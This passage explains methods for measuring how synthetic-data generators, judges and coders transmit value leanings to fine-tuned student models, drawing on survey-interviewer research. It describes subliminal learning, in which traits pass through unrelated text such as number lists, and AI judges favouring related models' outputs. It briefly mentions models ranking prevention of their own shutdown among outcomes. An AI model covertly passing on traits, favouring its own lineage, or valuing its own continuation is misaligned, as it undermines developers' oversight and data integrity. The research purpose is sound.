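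The test also measures more than values. Training Llama on 5,000 ordinary questions and answers, chosen without regard to animals, raised its score from 10.2 per cent to between 17 and 20 per cent, presumably because it became better at answering questions. Some of the gap between the three students could similarly reflect clearer or fuller answers. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which was also the generator whose student scored highest. If that student picked up Gemini's style, and the judge favours text that resembles its own, that would also raise the student's score.

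The comparison also uses only one student per generator. Brazilek and Tidmarsh ran their tests 30 times, which measures these particular students precisely but doesn't show how far a second student would differ from the first if the same generator wrote 1,000 new documents. The reported p-values, 0.0002 for Grok and 0.0009 for Claude compared with Gemini, can therefore reflect only how much the students' scores vary between runs of the test. If students from the same generator typically differed by five or six points, a gap of eight would be unremarkable.

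Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained students on generated lists of numbers and found that the random seed used to generate the data affected the result much more than the seed used in training. To measure a generator effect properly, a researcher would need several students per generator, each trained on a freshly generated dataset, because retraining on the same documents would miss much of the variation between datasets.

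A difference between students may also fade with further training. In a separate experiment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared a student trained on documents about animals with one trained on questions and answers about animals. The first scored 76.8 per cent and the second 40.4 per cent. After both trained on 5,000 unrelated examples, they scored 52.2 and 51.7 per cent. A developer who fine-tunes a student again after training it on synthetic data should therefore test it again after the final round.

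### Opinions carried by answers to ordinary tasks

The animal documents were about the value itself, but generators also write a great deal of data that has no obvious connection with values, such as answers to maths problems. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether opinions can pass to a student through such data.

They first created teachers with known leanings, using American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on different mixtures of the two groups' answers. To measure a model's leaning, they counted the questions on which it gave group 1's majority answer, n₁, and those on which it gave group 2's, n₂. The agreement score is

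Agr = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

A score of 0.5 means the model sides with both groups equally often, and a score of 1 means it always sides with group 1 when it sides with either. One teacher was trained on a mixture with 60 per cent Democratic answers and another on a mixture with 40 per cent. Training exaggerated the imbalance, giving them agreement scores of 0.72 and 0.26.

The researchers then had each teacher answer 5,000 questions from each of three standard test sets. In WinoGrande, the teacher chooses which of two options sensibly completes a sentence. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GSM8K has school maths problems with written solutions. Smaller models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families learned to reproduce the answers. The training data contained no opinion questions or explicit references to the groups.

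Finally, the researchers gave the students the opinion questions and compared them in pairs. Let S⁺ be the student of the teacher that leans towards group 1, and S⁻ the student of the teacher that leans towards group 2. The preference gap is

Δ = Agr(S⁺) − Agr(S⁻)

If S⁺ scored 0.55 and S⁻ scored 0.48, the gap would be 0.07. A positive gap means the students differ in the same direction as their teachers.

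The pairing matters because a student's score depends on more than its teacher. Suppose that each score is the sum of the student's score before training (s), the change that any teacher's answers to these tasks would cause (d), and the change due to the particular teacher's leaning (t⁺ or t⁻). Then

Δ = (s + d + t⁺) − (s + d + t⁻) = t⁺ − t⁻

Comparing students of paired teachers cancels out the student's original leaning and the general effect of practising maths, just as comparing interviewers cancels out the shift common to all of them. With only one teacher, a student that moved towards the Democrats might have moved that way after any maths training. The teachers in each pair had the same base model, kind of training and tasks, and differed by design only in the mixture of opinions. Real generators such as Gemini and Claude differ in many other ways, which makes the three-generator comparison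 much harder to interpret.

The gap was positive for all three test sets, all three student models, all three ways of grouping respondents (by party, education and religion) and all five procedures used to train the teachers. The students even differed on opinion questions that their teachers had not trained on. The GSM8K result is especially informative because the maths solutions contained no options to choose from. The teachers had learned to express opinions by choosing numbered options, so a student might otherwise have picked up a habit of choosing certain numbers.

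The gap doesn't measure any shift that both students shared. The teachers' leanings were also strong by design. In a typical pair, one teacher scored 0.97 on education and the other scored 0.23. Commercial generators may be much closer together.

The teachers' accuracy may also affect how much of a leaning reaches the students. When both teachers choose the same option on a multiple-choice question, their students receive identical training, so the whole gap between the students must come from questions on which the teachers disagree. These teachers had trained only on opinions and were not especially good at the tasks. Two highly accurate generators would choose the same option almost every time, so a leaning would have fewer chances to reach the students. But open-ended questions, such as how to advise a daughter with a job offer abroad, have no correct option, and two generators will almost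 never answer them in the same words.

All of the students learned by imitating their teachers' answers, as in supervised fine-tuning, and not from preference pairs. Bhatia and colleagues found that standard preference pairs rarely changed a model's stances, so a leaning that students easily pick up by imitation might have less effect when they learn from pairs.

### Subliminal learning and its critics

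An earlier finding makes it more plausible that maths solutions could carry a political leaning. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which a student acquires a trait from a teacher's text although the text has nothing to do with the trait. In Nief and colleagues' explanation of the method, a researcher instructs the teacher to love cats and then has it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removes everything except correctly formatted numbers. The student trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction, and when asked for its favourite animal, it says "cat" more often than before.

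The instruction probably makes the teacher slightly more likely to choose certain digits. Training the student to imitate those digits changes its weights, which also affects what it says about animals. In support of this, other researchers found that the effect disappeared when they excluded from training the digits on which the cat-loving teacher and an ordinary model would differ.

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is a by-product of a particular training method. *Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, is a cheap way to fine-tune a model. It leaves the original weights alone and learns a correction to add to them. If W₀ is a table of original weights, the new table is

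W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where B is a tall, narrow table with r columns, A is a short, wide table with r rows, and α sets the size of the correction. The number r is the *rank*. If W₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts only 64,000. A low rank forces the student to imitate the teacher with a simple correction.

Subliminal learning strengthened and then weakened as the rank increased, which would be unexpected if it were a general property of training on a model's text. One experiment used Qwen2.5-7B as teacher and student, with wolves as the teacher's favourite animal. The student mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before training, 9.1 per cent after training at rank 4, 50.4 per cent at rank 32 and 10.3 per cent at rank 512. With full fine-tuning, the effect disappeared. The researchers suspect that at certain ranks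 the easiest way to reproduce the digits is to adopt the preference that produced them, whereas a student with more adjustable weights can learn the digits directly.

The effect also depended on the wording around the question. During training, a standard opening instruction told the student that it was Qwen, a helpful assistant. When the researchers removed that instruction before asking about animals, the share of the rank-32 student's answers that mentioned wolves fell from 50.4 to 12.9 per cent. Switching off the correction only at the word "Qwen" also largely removed the effect. On this evidence, subliminal learning is a fragile way for a trait to spread, at least in the open models they tested.

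Nief and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the argument. Cloud and colleagues found their strongest and most consistent effects when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models. The same explanation may apply to these results if the service uses LoRA, but it fails if the service uses full fine-tuning. LoRA is also common in commercial fine-tuning services, so even an artefact of LoRA could affect many of the models people use.

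Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, suggest that some studies may have overlooked transfer because they looked only for the teacher's own trait. They gave teachers a favourite colour, animal or city from a list of 30 and trained a student on each teacher's text. Then they calculated how much more likely each of the 30 answers had become. For a teacher with trait z and a possible answer z′, the measure is

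SL(z, z′) = average of log [P(z′ after training) / P(z′ before training)]

taken over ten ways of asking the question. A teacher that loved emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". Across 900 teachers in 30 experimental conditions, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait in 678 cases. The effect was still far from random. Chance alone would put the teacher's own trait first in one case out of 30, or 30 cases in all, and it came first in 222. In every condition, related traits also gained more on average than unrelated ones.

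This pattern appeared in five open models and with several kinds of text, including maths solutions and code. One of the models was Llama 3.1, in which Nief and colleagues had found no subliminal learning. The two findings are compatible because Nief and colleagues counted how often an answer contained the name of the teacher's animal, and this measure misses small changes in probability and increases for related animals. If cultural values behave like colours, a generator that leans towards family duty might make its student more traditional overall, and a test limited to questions about duty to parents would understate the effect, but nobody has shown this for cultural values.

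Zhao and Zhong used LoRA at rank 8 throughout, so their results cannot settle the argument about LoRA. Their teachers and students also always started from the same model. Liu and colleagues used student models from three families, only one of which was the teachers' own, so their result shows that opinions can pass between unrelated models through task data. But they also trained the students with LoRA. It remains unclear whether the transfer would survive full fine-tuning, and whether it works in the same way as in the experiments with numbers.

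Advice can express values openly, and a student can learn them by ordinary imitation, so for most preference data the disputed hidden transfer would be an additional route. The dispute matters more to a developer who hopes to remove a generator's leanings by deleting every item that expresses them. If hidden transfer is robust, the remaining items could still carry the leaning, and a test that examines only the data's visible content would miss it.

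### Values that the student brings with it

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models, all built from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma.

The researchers asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score each reward model gave every word in its vocabulary. They then used a list of words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. Words for *agency* concern individual goals, such as freedom, success and ability. Words for *communion* concern relationships, such as love, family and friendship.

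Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words (about individual goals) higher and communion words (about relationships) lower than those built on Gemma did. The pattern flipped when the question was about the worst thing ever, as it should if the scores reflect values and not just how common the words are. The differences were of medium size, between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations. Both groups still had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring answers, with averages of five and zero for Gemma-based models and 3.67 and 2.33 for Llama-based models.

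Different preference data could have caused this, but one developer had trained both a Gemma-based and a Llama-based reward model on the same data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variations of "Freedom". Christian and colleagues then found the same contrast in the underlying language models, including versions that had only gone through pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. The difference therefore existed before any preference training.

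They confirmed this with a calculation that treats Llama as if it were a version of Gemma that someone had trained with rewards, and works out what those rewards must have been. Reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely the higher its reward. Working backwards, the implied reward for answer y to question x is, apart from a constant and a scale factor,

r(x, y) = log P_Llama(y | x) − log P_Gemma(y | x)

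The researchers weighted this difference by the average probability that the two models give the answer, so that words neither model is likely to produce do not distort the result. Of more than 85,000 possible answers to the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" had the highest implied reward, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 combinations of Llama and Gemma models that they compared, and the gap generally grew with model size.

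Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma to test whether preference data would remove the inherited difference. They kept the settings identical and varied the source and amount of data. They describe the difference as "surprisingly durable", so a developer cannot count on ordinary preference training to erase it.

Agency and communion resemble the two sides of the daughter's choice between her career and her father's care. One-word answers are very different from advice, but the results make it plausible that two reward models trained on the same marked pairs could still score the drafts differently. A developer who saw the final student favour leaving might then attribute that leaning to the generator when it came from the reward model or the student itself.

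A hypothetical example shows how large the error could be. A developer trains a Llama-based student and a Gemma-based student on data from each of two generators, then counts how often each student advises people to put family first.

| | Llama-based student | Gemma-based student |
|---|---|---|
| Data from generator A | 40% | 50% |
| Data from generator B | 50% | 60% |

Changing the generator changes the score by 10 points in either column. If the developer had trained only the Llama-based student on A's data and only the Gemma-based student on B's, the difference would have been 20 points, twice the true effect. With the opposite pairing, both students would have scored 50 per cent, hiding the generator's effect. Either pairing would mix the effect of the generator with that of the student's base model, just as sending each interviewer to a different neighbourhood mixes the effects of interviewer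 and neighbourhood.

To avoid it, a developer can use the same base model for every student, and the same reward model if there is one. This takes less compute, but the result applies only to that base model. Alternatively, the developer can train several base models on every generator's data, as in the table, which also shows whether some students pick up a generator's leaning more readily than others. Liu and colleagues found such a difference, with the weakest transfer to their Qwen student, so a generator that appears harmless with one base model may not be harmless with another.

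## Measuring the values that the data express

Training several students on each generator's data is expensive, but a developer can look for a generator's leanings before any training by scoring its responses. The *coder* is the person, word list or model that does this scoring. Unlike the judge, the coder only records which values a finished response expresses.

Suppose the coder gives each response a score v, from 0 if it fully favours the father's care to 1 if it fully favours the daughter's career. Write v₊ for the preferred response's score and v₋ for the rejected one's. Each pair then has two numbers:

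content = (v₊ + v₋) / 2

choice = v₊ − v₋

The content score describes the two responses the generator wrote, and the choice score describes which way the judge leaned in choosing between them. If the content score is 1, both responses favour the career, so the choice score must be 0.

### Three ways to code one pair

The first generator's pair from the opening example might read like this in short form:

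- Draft A: "This job is an opportunity to use your skills. Take it, hire a carer and fly home every few months."
- Draft B, marked as better: "Take the job. Your father's love and support got you this far, and he would not want you to turn it down."

| Coding method | Draft A | Draft B | Content | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice: tradition (0) or self-direction (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
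| Word list: agency words as a share of agency and communion words | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| World Values Survey: traditional (0) to secular-rational (1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.5 |
| World Values Survey: survival (0) to self-expression (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In a forced choice, the coder decides which of two named values a response favours. Both drafts tell the daughter to go, so both score 1. This method captures the advice however the writer words it, but it doesn't measure how strongly a response leans or detect values that the developer did not name. It also requires the coder to score a compromise, such as the second generator's suggestion of a year's delay, as favouring one side. Adding a "balanced" category worth 0.5 solves this.

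With a word list, researchers can measure values by counting words instead of judging the text. The Big Two dictionary lists words for agency and communion, the two categories on which Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models differed. Draft A contains the agency words "opportunity" and "skills", and draft B contains the communion words "love" and "support". The count therefore suggests that the judge preferred communion, although draft B uses the father's love as a reason to leave him.

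Christian and colleagues explain that psychologists validate such lists by checking whether the counts agree with experiments or with people's self-descriptions. A validated list can still match the wrong words. Many entries are word stems, so "achiev*" covers "achieve" and "achievement", but "win*" also covers "winter" and "wing". To avoid this, Christian and colleagues wrote out plausible completions by hand, which gave them 963 words.

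The Moral Foundations Dictionary has finer categories: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. It could separate advice that appeals to compassion from advice that appeals to obedience. But *The Extended Moral Foundations Dictionary* points out that a small group of experts chose the original dictionary's words, and that each word either belongs to a category or doesn't, with no degrees in between. Wang and Inbar note that studies of ideology and moral language in political texts found inconsistent results, depending on the dictionary used.

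The reward models give another reason for caution. When the question was about the worst thing ever, the difference between the two families reversed for care words, as it had for agency and communion. It did not reverse for authority, loyalty and sanctity, so those scores probably reflect something other than approval.

The World Values Survey asks people in many countries about their beliefs, and the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel summarised the answers in two dimensions. The first runs from traditional and religious values to secular-rational ones, and the second from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) scored chatbot responses 1 if they were secular-rational or self-expressive, 0 if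 they were traditional or survival-oriented, and 0.5 if they were balanced. Draft B recommends the job but defers to the father's wishes, so a coder might call it balanced on the first dimension.

These scores allow a comparison with real populations, but the dimensions are broad and, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, don't cover all variation in values. A single survey question can come closer to the daughter's case. One measures agreement with the statement "Adult children have the duty to provide long-term care for their parents", as worded in *Family policy from a global perspective*. In Germany, 48 per cent of respondents agreed and 36 per cent disagreed, according to the counts in IHSN's survey catalogue entry *World Values Survey* (2023). A coder could record how far each draft implies agreement with that statement.

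For advice about a known conflict, a forced choice with a balanced category fits best, because it scores what the response recommends. A word list is a useful cross-check because, unlike a language model, it cannot favour text that resembles its own output. The developer also has to choose prompts on which the values conflict. *Value Imprint* (2024) classified the human values in three preference datasets and found that wisdom/knowledge and information seeking dominated, so an average over such data would reveal little about family or autonomy.

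### Values that never reach the judge

A generator can narrow the options before a judge compares them. Zhang and colleagues had 21 models respond to everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel, and examined the responses in sets of four. Averaged over the models, only 30 per cent of the sets contained at least one survival-oriented response and 15 per cent at least one traditional response, so a judge who preferred traditional advice would usually have had none to choose.

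The choice scores alone would not show this. Suppose that in 800 of 1,000 pairs about careers and parents, both drafts favour the career, and in the other 200 the drafts differ. If the judge picks the career draft in 100 of those 200, the average choice score is 0 and the judge looks even-handed. But 900 of the 1,000 preferred responses favour the career, and a student that imitates them will learn that leaning.

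A developer can also make the opposite mistake and underestimate the judge's leaning. If the judge picks the career draft in 140 of the 200 mixed pairs, the average choice score over all 1,000 pairs is only (140 − 60)/1,000 = 0.08, even though the judge favours the career in 70 per cent of the pairs where the responses differ. A developer should therefore report the content score for every pair but measure the judge's leaning only on the mixed pairs.

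### Giving the generator the questionnaire

Content scores show that generators differ, but not why. Survey researchers who suspect that interviewers' opinions affect answers can record those opinions first. Himelein (2015), in *Interviewer effects in subjective survey questions*, analysed a survey in Timor-Leste whose organisers had collected the interviewers' views before fieldwork. According to a World Bank blog post about the study, the subjective questions covered corruption, women's rights, land claims and settling local disputes. Interviewer effects were considerably stronger on these questions than on more objective ones, and the interviewers' beliefs influenced women more than men. *What is interviewer bias* describes a British survey about confectionery in which 100 interviewers filled in the entire questionnaire at their briefing, ostensibly for training, before conducting 1,730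 interviews.

A developer can do the same with generators by asking each model questions that match the coding scheme, many times and in separate conversations, before generating any data. If the model whose answers most favour family duty also writes the most family-centred advice, its own leaning becomes a more plausible cause than, for example, the length of its responses. But with only three generators, the rankings by answers and by advice would match by chance one time in six, so the developer needs several value questions or more generators.

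*Measuring Interviewer Characteristics Pertinent to Social Surveys* (Blom and Korbmacher, 2013) proposes asking interviewers about their expectations as well as their attitudes. For data that simulate a population, a developer could ask each generator what share of South Koreans would advise the daughter to stay. A generator with no preference could still distort the data if its estimate were wrong.

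### How much the answers shift

A model's answers depend heavily on how the developer asks the questions. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) asked nine models 62 questions from the World Values Survey. They asked each model every question 25 times in its original form and 25 times in each of 11 altered forms, for a total of 167,400 simulated interviews. The alterations included typing errors, paraphrases, reversed answer options and an added or removed middle option.

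All nine models favoured whichever option came last. Llama 3.1 8B chose the same answer more than 20 times as often when that answer was listed last as when it was listed first. The two most robust models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, kept exactly the same distribution of answers in just over half of the cases, while the smallest Llama did so in fewer than 5 per cent. This is a strict standard, since one changed answer in 25 counts as a difference. Still, a single wording in a single order is not enough, and a developer should rotate the options and average over several paraphrases.

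Changing the task around a question can affect a model's choices more than rewording the question. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices between two options from five models. The models made each choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no stated task. One experiment compared countries on traits such as having a more interesting culture. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task significantly altered the choices in 37 per cent of the comparisons. Paraphrasing did so in 10 per cent, and changing the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, did so in 5 per cent.

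In another experiment, the models chose between outcomes such as saving lives, receiving money and preventing their own shutdown. The overall ranking hardly changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96, but 60.8 per cent of the outcomes, averaged over the models, changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. Trhlik and colleagues also calculated how much a model valued one outcome relative to another. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across tasks was 2.47 times the smallest, so a model might value one outcome twice as much as another in one task and about five times as much in a different task.

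Leaving out the task does not produce a neutral measurement. The answers to bare questions were the second most unusual, after those for Reddit posts. Of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task and the small Llama 3.1 8B the least, so these results give no reason to expect more capable models to answer more consistently.

### Do the answers reveal values at all?

If the last option and the surrounding task can change a model's answer, a questionnaire may measure the situation rather than a value the model carries into its data. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, attribute part of the problem to direct questions. When they asked models to answer as people from particular countries, Llama refused up to 30 per cent of the time, and 40 per cent of Qwen's answers were 5 or 6 out of 10.

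Their alternative is to turn survey questions into dilemmas with two possible actions. Instead of asking how important religion is, they ask whether the model supports a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. They then read off the scores that the model assigns to the letters A and B before it answers. If z₁ is the score for the secular or self-expressive action and z₀ the score for the traditional or survival-oriented one, the probability of the first is

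P = exp(z₁) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₀)]

A P of 0.5 means that the model is equally likely to choose either action. The researchers randomly assign the actions to A and B so that a preference for one letter is not mistaken for a value. If a commercial service hides the scores, a developer can estimate P by asking the same question many times and counting the answers.

Two human reviewers and an AI model checked 300 of the scenarios for relevance, neutrality and realism, and 296 passed by majority vote. The researchers also gave 65 Vietnamese people both the direct questions and matching scenarios. Their answers to the two were significantly related on six of the ten topics in at least one statistical test. This is moderate evidence that the scenarios measure the same values as the direct questions, but on the other four topics they may measure something else.

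Scenarios reduce refusals and noncommittal answers, but context still influences the results. Trhlik and colleagues also used forced choices, and their results still changed with the task. A generator can affect a dataset without expressing the same values everywhere, as long as it leans consistently in the task the developer gives it. The developer should therefore embed the scenarios in that task, in this case writing advice under the actual specification. Stated preferences can be informative in such cases, as they were in the weekend experiment by Betley and colleagues. But the questionnaire can only help explain a difference between generators, and the evidence for that difference has to come from the data.

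### Why the coder must be unrelated to the generator

A coder who knows which model wrote a response may score it by the model's reputation, so the developer should remove the models' names and shuffle the responses. An AI coder can be biased even without the names. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, found that AI judges tend to favour student models trained on data from a model related to the judge. They count two models as related if they are the same model, if one was fine-tuned from the other or trained on its outputs, or if both belong to the same family, like GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo.

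The researchers gave 30,000 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and trained copies of the same student model on each generator's responses. The three generators then served as judges and compared the students' answers. Let W(i, j) be the win rate of the student trained by generator i when model j is the judge. Its average over the two judges is

A(i, j) = [W(i, i) + W(i, j)] / 2

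and the preference leakage score is

½ × {[W(i, i) − A(i, j)] / A(i, j) + [W(j, j) − A(j, i)] / A(j, i)}

If each student wins 60 per cent of comparisons when its own generator judges and 40 per cent when the other generator judges, both averages are 50 per cent and the score is 10/50, or 20 per cent. The table gives the scores for Mistral 7B students. Their training data came from GPT-4o and Gemini, except in the inheritance tests, where it came from models fine-tuned on those two models' responses.

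| Relationship between generator and judge | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator inherits from the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The bias varies with the models and the training method. Between GPT-4o and Llama, the score was close to zero for both student models tested. The bias also fell from 23.6 to 5.2 per cent when the students learned from preference pairs by direct preference optimisation instead of imitating responses. But it tended to be larger on subjective questions, and value coding is subjective. Li and colleagues measured judgements of quality, so the size of the bias in value coding is unknown. A related coder could plausibly share the generator's leaning and call a one-sided response balanced.

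The judges were close to chance at recognising their own students' responses, but a small classifier trained for the purpose identified which of three students had written a response 82.4 per cent of the time. The text therefore contains traces of its source, which may influence a judge even when it cannot identify that source. Having another model rewrite the responses in a different style roughly halved the score for one pair of generators, from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent. In a separate comparison with human judgements, paraphrasing did not reduce the bias. Rewriting could also alter the values the coder is supposed to record.

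A simpler precaution is to use a coder from a developer whose models generated none of the data. This does not guarantee independence, because companies rarely disclose which models' outputs they trained on.

### Why repeating the same coder proves little

If a developer codes every response twice with the same model, agreement between the two sets of codes does not show that they are correct. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) describes a pilot in which an AI judge scored 20 answers twice and gave identical scores. The reliability was 1.000, and it would have been the same if every score had been wrong.

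In the main study, Zhu built answers for which the correct verdicts were known and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether each one contained particular statements. The model accepted 10.4 per cent of the statements that were absent but rejected only 0.1 per cent of those that were present. Averaging repeated verdicts cannot remove these errors, because nearly all of them run in the same direction. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found the same problem when 12 AI judges repeatedly scored student essays. Averaging made each judge's scores more stable but did not bring them to human-level accuracy. On a 1,000-point scale, the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points, although all 12 correlated about equally well with human scores.

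How much such errors matter depends on whether they affect all generators equally. Let p be the true share of a generator's responses that favour the career. Let a be the share of family-centred responses that the coder wrongly records as favouring the career, and b the share of career-centred responses that it wrongly records as favouring the family. The recorded share is then

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p

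If a coder's error rates are the same for two generators, the recorded gap between them is (1 − a − b) times the true gap, where a is the share of responses lacking a value that are coded as expressing it, and b is the share expressing the value that are coded as lacking it. The AI coder that Zhang and colleagues used was right on 80 to 91 per cent of responses with known labels. If a and b were equal for that coder, a true gap of 10 points would be recorded as about 6 to 8.

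Unequal errors are worse, because they can create a gap where none exists. Suppose that half of each generator's responses favour the career and that b is 5 per cent for both. If a is 5 per cent for one generator and 25 per cent for the other, the coder records 50 per cent of the first generator's responses as favouring the career and 60 per cent of the second's. Coding the responses again would reproduce this false 10-point gap.

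If several coders from different developers all find the same gap, a peculiarity of one coder is unlikely to be the cause. The developer should also vary the instructions, since "Does this response favour her career?" and "Does this response put her father second?" may produce different codes from the same model. In Zhu's simulations, varying the instructions revealed such differences even when the coder was perfectly consistent under each wording. But three wordings are too few to estimate the variance due to wording precisely. In one simulation, the estimate averaged 0.177, with a standard deviation of 0.183 between simulated studies.

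Coders may still share an error, so people should code a subset of the responses without knowing which model wrote them. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 human-scored essays were enough to remove most of the correctable error. The correction removed a judge's general harshness or leniency but not its disagreements with people about particular essays.

A test for generator effects needs a larger subset, because the developer must estimate a and b separately for each generator. With 50 family-centred responses from one generator and a true a of 10 per cent, the estimate of a has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. At least two people should code each response, since human coders also bring their own values. The developer should keep these responses for later checks, because updating an AI coder can change how it codes. In Sunkavalli's study, updating a judge to a newer version shifted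 its scores by as much as 133 points out of 1,000.

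## Assigning prompts to generators at random

Even an accurate coder can record only that two generators' responses differ, not why. If the generators answered different prompts, the prompts could have caused the difference, so the developer has to decide which generator answers which prompts before collecting any responses.

### Preparing the test

Before assigning any prompts, the developer should settle the specification and choose the prompts by their text alone, without having seen any responses. The prompts should come from people or from a model that is not one of the generators, since a model that writes a prompt can partly determine the answer. Every generator then receives the same specification, word for word.

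The developer next sorts the prompts into *strata*, groups that share a topic, a language and a target population. Four topics, two languages and two populations make 16 strata, and 15 prompts in each make 240. With three generators, the developer shuffles each stratum and gives five of its prompts to each generator. If the developer shuffled all 240 together, chance could give one generator far more of the Korean questions about parents. Survey organisations can randomise interviewers in the same way. *Correcting for selection bias in HIV prevalence estimates*, a study of seven African countries, cites earlier work showing that random assignment of interviewers within geographic areas is feasible and does little harm to a survey's quality.

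Each generator also has to stay the same throughout the test. A commercial model's name can refer to different versions over time, so the developer should request a dated version where the provider offers one, and fix the temperature, the maximum length and any standing instructions. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) used identical settings for all its models, including a temperature of 0, which removes most of the randomness. A test of a planned dataset should use the settings that will produce the dataset, because the results may not hold for other settings. A larger test doesn't solve this problem, because extra prompts average out the differences between prompts but not the effect of a temperature that all the responses share (*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, 2026).

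The developer should send the requests in random order, so that an outage or an unannounced update does not affect one generator alone. The log should record every attempt, with the prompt, its stratum, the model version, the settings, the time, the full text and the outcome (answered, partly answered, refused or failed for technical reasons). Refusals need their own code because a blank or a zero can be mistaken for a result. When refusals left fewer than two valid answers to a survey question, *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) marked the model's variability as undefined rather than zero, which would have made a model that refused look perfectly consistent.

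### Three ways to share out the prompts

A developer can assign each prompt to one generator at random, as interpenetrated survey designs assign respondents to interviewers. The developer can also send every prompt to every generator, which statisticians call *full crossing*, or send each prompt to a few generators chosen at random.

The layouts differ in precision because prompts differ. A question about a dying father will draw family-centred advice from almost any model. Let σ_p² be the variance that comes from the prompts, σ_e² the remaining variance among one generator's responses, and m the number of responses per generator. If each prompt goes to one generator, the difference between two generators' averages has a variance of

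2(σ_p² + σ_e²)/m

With full crossing, both averages contain the same prompts, so the prompts' contribution cancels and the variance is

2σ_e²/m

If each prompt goes to r of the k generators at random, a generator's responses can still be compared with others to the same prompt, though with fewer of them. Using only such comparisons, the variance is roughly

2σ_e²/(mE), where E = k(r − 1)/[r(k − 1)]

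The table applies these formulas to three generators and 1,200 responses scored 0 or 1. It assumes a total variance of 0.25, with 60 per cent of it due to the prompts.

| Layout | Different prompts | Responses per generator | Standard error of a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generator per prompt | 1,200 | 400 | 3.5 points |
| Two of the three per prompt | 600 | 400 | 2.6 points |
| All three per prompt | 400 | 400 | 2.2 points |

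With one generator per prompt, the developer would need 3,000 responses to match the precision of full crossing. Stratifying narrows the gap by removing the part of the prompts' variance that lies between strata. The gap is also smaller if prompts account for less of the variance. If they accounted for 10 per cent, full crossing would reduce the standard error by only 5 per cent.

Full crossing is impractical in surveys because a respondent would have to answer the same questions for all 20 interviewers, and by the second interview would remember the first. *Determinants of unit nonresponse in multi-mode data collection* notes that even allocating interviewers at random is expensive and difficult to organise. A generator can answer each prompt in a new conversation, with no trace of the others, at little cost. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee,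 Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of about $0.67 for one human preference label and puts the cost of scoring a sample with GPT-4o at about $0.005. If a response also costs half a cent, the 1,200 responses in the table cost $6. Long advice from an expensive model would cost more, but probably still less than paying people to code it.

Crossing the generators with every prompt in a dataset multiplies the cost of generation by the number of generators. A developer can instead cross them on a few hundred prompts as a test, then produce the rest of the data with one generator or a few chosen at random.

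Repeating each prompt many times is probably a poor use of the budget. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang and Diggans (2026) had nine open models generate preferences about air travel, restaurants and consumer products. Each model's most probable answers settled quickly under repeated sampling, but the models disagreed widely with each other, and the choice of model affected the results more than the wording of the prompt did. If the same holds for advice, adding prompts and generators will reveal more than adding repeats.

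### What UltraFeedback's records can show

ULTRAFEEDBACK uses the random-few layout on a large scale, with four models drawn at random from 17 to answer each prompt. It took about 256,000 responses, while full crossing would have taken 1,087,439. Each generator answered about 15,000 prompts, and any two share about 2,800. With r = 4 and k = 17, E is 0.80, so each response provides about 80 per cent as much information as it would under full crossing.

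An analyst can compare the generators using the public copy of the data on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models. Each entry gives the prompt, its source, the names of the four models, and their responses and ratings. For each response, Cui and colleagues also drew a principle at random from a set that depended on the prompt's source and added it to the model's instructions. Among prompts from the same source, the principles therefore add noise but do not favour one generator over another. An independent coder could score the values in the responses, and any systematic difference between generators on the same prompts would be a generator effect.

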